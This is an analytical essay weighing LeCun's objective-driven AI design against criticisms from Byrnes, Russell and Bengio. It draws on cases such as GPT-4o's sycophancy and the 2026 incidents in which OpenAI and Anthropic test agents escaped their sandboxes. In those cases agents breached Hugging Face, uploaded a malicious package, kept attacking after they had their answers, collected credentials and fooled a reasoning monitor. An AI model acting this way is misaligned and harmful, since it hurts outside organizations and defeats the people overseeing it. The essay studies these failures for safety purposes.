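LeCun agrees that today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are unsafe, though for a different reason. He thinks they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how a pure language model produces one word after another without searching for the output that best meets a goal. Some newer systems generate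 many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which LeCun considers a very primitive form of search.

### Objective-driven AI

His alternative is objective-driven AI, which he set out in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, presented it as a path to systems that are "steerable and safe". The safety argument depends on how four parts of the design work together:

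- The **world model** predicts what state the world will be in if the system takes a given action.
- The **intrinsic cost** turns a state, real or predicted, into a single number measuring the system's "discomfort". Engineers hard-wire it, and the system cannot change it by learning.
- The **trainable critic** learns from experience to estimate what the intrinsic cost will be later on.
- The **planner** searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.

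Suppose such a robot has to carry coffee across a room where a child is playing. Its world model predicts that the direct route would cause a collision, and that going around the table would take ten seconds longer but hit nobody. A guardrail against collisions rules out the direct route, so the robot goes around. It does not need to have practised in a room with a child, provided that its world model predicts the collision and the guardrail counts it as harmful.

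A guardrail that the system consults every time it plans is a real improvement over a safeguard that exists only in training. LeCun told TIME that such a system "by construction" cannot produce an output that violates its guardrails. If he means a strict prohibition, the guardrail also avoids the problem of setting a penalty too low, because no amount of coffee can outweigh a prohibition.

But the system can only apply its guardrails to what it predicts. If the world model misses the child, or the guardrail's definition of harm omits a particular injury, the robot can follow its rules perfectly and still hurt someone. A prohibition on disabling humans also does not cover blocking corridors.

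VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes LeCun as saying that with these systems, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". LeCun means this to be reassuring, but it also describes the paperclip maximizer. In 2019 LeCun had defended existing AI systems on the ground that they could not find new ways to pursue an objective, which objective-driven AI would do. Russell's argument about fixed objectives therefore applies more directly to LeCun's design than to those earlier systems.

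The 2022 paper is also in tension with LeCun's 2019 view that only an incompetent builder would leave no way to add new terms to the objective. It says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to both learning and external modification, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Engineers could presumably still shut the system down and install a new version, and a separate module can adjust the cost for different tasks. But protecting an objective from tampering makes it harder to correct, so the builder has to get more of it right at the start.

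### Byrnes's criticism

The most detailed criticism of the design comes from Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give such a system good motivations. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI. But he says that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost, and that LeCun's few suggestions would probably make things worse.

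Some of LeCun's suggestions give the machine reasons to escape control. His paper mentions costs for hunger (such as a low battery) and pain, and a drive for curiosity. A machine that minimizes hunger and realises that people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. A curious machine has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from interesting things. Byrnes argues that deleting these terms would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for the system to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives.

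The paper also suggests social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. LeCun did not explain how to compute these, so Byrnes tried to fill in the details. In his version, people would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is happy or in pain. Engineers would then train a neural network to reproduce the scores, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

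Byrnes then imagines the machine strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin so that they praise it constantly. The network might score this scene very highly for human company, joy and praise, and detect no pain. He does not think the machine would necessarily do this, just as he does not seek out heroin himself, although he would presumably enjoy it. But he sees no strong reason in the design to expect that it wouldn't.

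He argues more generally that planning undermines the guardrails. The frozen network will make mistakes on scenes unlike its training examples, and so will the critic when it judges unfamiliar plans. Random mistakes might seldom matter, but the planner searches a huge range of possible actions for those with the lowest predicted cost, and such a search tends to find plans that the critic wrongly scores as excellent. Bengio had made the same point about a generator that learns to exploit a fixed discriminator. The safeguards therefore have to become more accurate as the system gets better at planning.

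This is the strongest technical reason to doubt that safeguards would be enough, though it does not affect all guardrails equally. A limit on how hard a robot's arm can push is easy to measure, and clever planning will not make a working sensor read 500 newtons as 50. Such limits could make a factory robot very safe. But a superintelligence would need a guardrail against harming people in general, which has to recognise harm in situations nobody has seen before.

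Byrnes admits he was guessing at how LeCun would build the social drives, and LeCun could have something better in mind. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might address the problems. Byrnes expects some people to say that a vision paper can leave details for later. He answers that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, whether it would care about humans would not be a detail, and work should stop until someone had settled that question.

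### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

In February 2026 LeCun defended his design against a proposal from Bengio. According to LeCun's post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should be like idealized human scientists and make predictions without having any goals, since goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun disagreed with "the whole premise" and said no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but recommended the "exact opposite" approach, in which AI systems have goals, including guardrails, and can do nothing except fulfil them.

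LeCun is right that a system needs an objective of some kind, if that includes the objective used in training. A weather model learns by reducing its forecasting errors, but it can be very useful without trying to change the weather. This is closer to what Bengio wants. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One of its uses would be to monitor AI agents and act as a guardrail for them, and he did not want it to replace every agent.

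The two proposals could therefore be combined. LeCun's planner needs a way to predict whether a plan would cause harm, and Bengio wants to build a predictor that could do this and has no goals of its own. The predictor would still have to be accurate on the strange plans that a powerful planner finds, so Byrnes's problem would remain. Neither LeCun nor Bengio claims that today's language models have guardrails they cannot break.

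AMI Labs says its systems will plan actions "subject to safety guardrails", but it does not appear to have published a demonstration of this. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from September.

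## What builders have done with real AI systems

LeCun predicts that competent builders will foresee serious dangers and correct whatever they miss. Companies have now built enough AI systems that we can compare his prediction with what developers do. None of those systems was a superintelligence, so the record cannot settle the argument, but it does show how skilled, well-funded developers choose objectives, test for problems and respond when something goes wrong.

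### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people then used each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its own excessive focus on short-term feedback.

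A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

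OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave these signals, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the weight, the totals are

honest: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

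If the thumbs signal has half the weight, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training now favours flattery. The change happens when the signal passes 37.5 per cent of the weight. Nobody has to remove a safeguard or ask for flattery, and engineers who don't know these scores can't tell where that threshold is.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. But user approval is a poor test for sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

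OpenAI then corrected the mistake quickly. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case supports Russell's view that capable engineers can give an AI system the wrong objective, and LeCun's view that they will correct it. Thumbs-up ratings, like the clicks that Facebook once maximized, were a sensible measure of what people wanted, but able engineers relied on them too much. OpenAI reversed its decision within days. This was easier because users could see the flattery, the company still had the old model, and GPT-4o, like Facebook's software, did not resist the change.

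### Bad goals on purpose, and goals nobody gave

LeCun's argument is about the people who build AI, but once a system exists, other people can give it goals too. In April 2023 an anonymous user launched ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT, and told it to destroy humanity. Auto-GPT is a program that lets a language model break a goal into steps and attempt them. ChaosGPT looked up nuclear weapons online and posted threats on Twitter. It did no real damage because the system was weak, not because its user had good sense.

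*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked for instrumental goals that nobody had asked for. The experiment compared language models trained directly by reinforcement learning to achieve goals, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback about their answers. The researchers expected direct training to produce more instrumental goals, since it can reward any strategy that works. One model given the task of making money tried to copy itself. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, but behaviour in an artificial test is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools and real obstacles.

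### The agents that left their tests

Better evidence came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organizations' systems.

The OpenAI agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find a software weakness and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to have no open internet access, but each sandbox could reach a shared internal service for installing software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to get online and to leave messages for one another. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for the test answers.

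Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky strategies as they spent more effort. OpenAI says training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat.

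Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right flag. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, and they wanted to pass this second check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra work did not raise their scores. This is fairly close to Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its million paperclips.

The incident also gives some support to instrumental convergence. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Others saw what was happening and refused to take part. One agent hesitated over the harm it might do, then continued when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The agents had no common purpose as simple as making paperclips, and they often got in each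 other's way.

OpenAI took much longer to correct this problem than it had with GPT-4o. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand why this mattered. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face a few days later. OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first warning.

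OpenAI already had safeguards that could have helped, but it had not applied them to these internal tests. In later experiments, the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, it had also described pausing a different unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

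Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents of its own. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, it reported that an outside partner had built the tests. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and a flag to retrieve from a target machine. The prompts did not say which systems Claude was allowed to attack. They said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on.

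In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

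These incidents were rare. When Anthropic first disclosed three of them in July, it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed all four incidents and found no others as serious. But a single run put malicious software on fifteen systems belonging to other people.

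### LeCun's explanation

Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about these incidents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview for Fortune. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun replied. He called their sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable", and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

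Much of this fits the evidence. You do not need a survival instinct or malice to explain why an agent looking for a flag breaks into a computer. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, tried to hide their actions, or worked with other agents. It also believes the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

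But the paperclip maximizer has no malice either, and on the familiar reading of the story it too does exactly what people asked. Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to enter Hugging Face, and OpenAI says their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". LeCun's description is accurate only if "what they've been asked to do" means the literal task of getting the flag, without the limits any sensible person would take for granted. Russell had been warning him since 2019 about the difference between the literal task and the task with those limits.

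LeCun's criticism of the sandboxes is a bigger problem for his own argument. In 2023 he was counting on people to test powerful systems thoroughly in sandboxes, but he now says that leading developers cannot build a decent one. If he is right, a company can build some of the world's most capable AI without being competent at containing it, and his argument depends on those two abilities going together.

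LeCun could reply that these agents were far too weak to threaten humanity, and that builders will take more care when the danger is greater. They may, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing how well their models could attack computer systems, so they had good reason to take containment seriously. He could also say that other builders, perhaps his own company with its objective-driven AI, would do better. That would not help much unless the less careful companies stopped building.

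"Horribly designed" is also a little unfair to OpenAI. The company had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI made serious mistakes, especially in missing the early warnings, but a sandbox that contains one model may not contain another that is better at finding flaws. Anthropic's misconfiguration fits LeCun's description better.

### Why the agents carried on

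A leaky sandbox explains how an agent can reach a real company, but not why the agent keeps attacking when it has good evidence that the company is real.

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were mostly operational failures. Its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, so it seemed that they had attacked real systems by mistake. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now thought the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task.

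The evidence came partly from rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from chosen points and changing what the model saw. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

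The other models did somewhat better. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its surroundings as real, but it continued in most reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it was not authorized.

The reruns show that correcting a mistaken belief would not always have been enough to stop Mythos 5. None of this proves that the model knew the truth and ignored it, and Anthropic's examination of its internal activity gave only weak support for that idea.

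Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case that LeCun's explanation fits even less well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. One could blame the institute for allowing internet access, and it has since changed its practice. But the model's behaviour was also part of the problem. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and its models' alignment.

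Claude was tested without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and it was told to hack something. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. LeCun is therefore right that better engineering could have prevented much of the harm. But if a much more capable system could not be trusted to stop, it would be risky to depend on a perfect sandbox to contain it.

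### What the companies corrected

Both companies made substantial changes. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to safety and security work, and still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in late August. It called the incident a "warning shot". This is good evidence for LeCun, who expects dangerous faults to appear in systems weak enough for people to survive them. It also shows that a company will sometimes slow down despite commercial pressure.

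Anthropic has some evidence that its models are improving. It built a simulated exercise like the one in which Mythos 5 had uploaded the malicious package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. But 30 per cent is still a lot, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so their behaviour in a real system might be better or worse.

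Anthropic's earlier checks had not revealed how serious the problem was. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy. Each company added the missing test after the failure, which helps with similar failures but not necessarily with new kinds.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors would reliably catch behaviour like this, but that a separate monitor, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated, so it found no real harm. Anyone who uses one AI to police another, as LeCun proposes, has to deal with this problem. Bengio warned of a similar one, a discriminator with a blind spot.

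The evaluation organization METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusions are an informed judgement, based on a fairly light review that relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

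This matters a lot for LeCun's claim that people will correct faulty safeguards in time. In 2025 and 2026 they had time because the systems could not do catastrophic damage while people worked out what was wrong. People may not have that time with more capable systems, as Bengio warned, and a company cannot correct a fault that its tests fail to find. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has made it safer or only taught it to pass.

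The capability limits that METR relied on may not last long either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research, drawing on much more non-public information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
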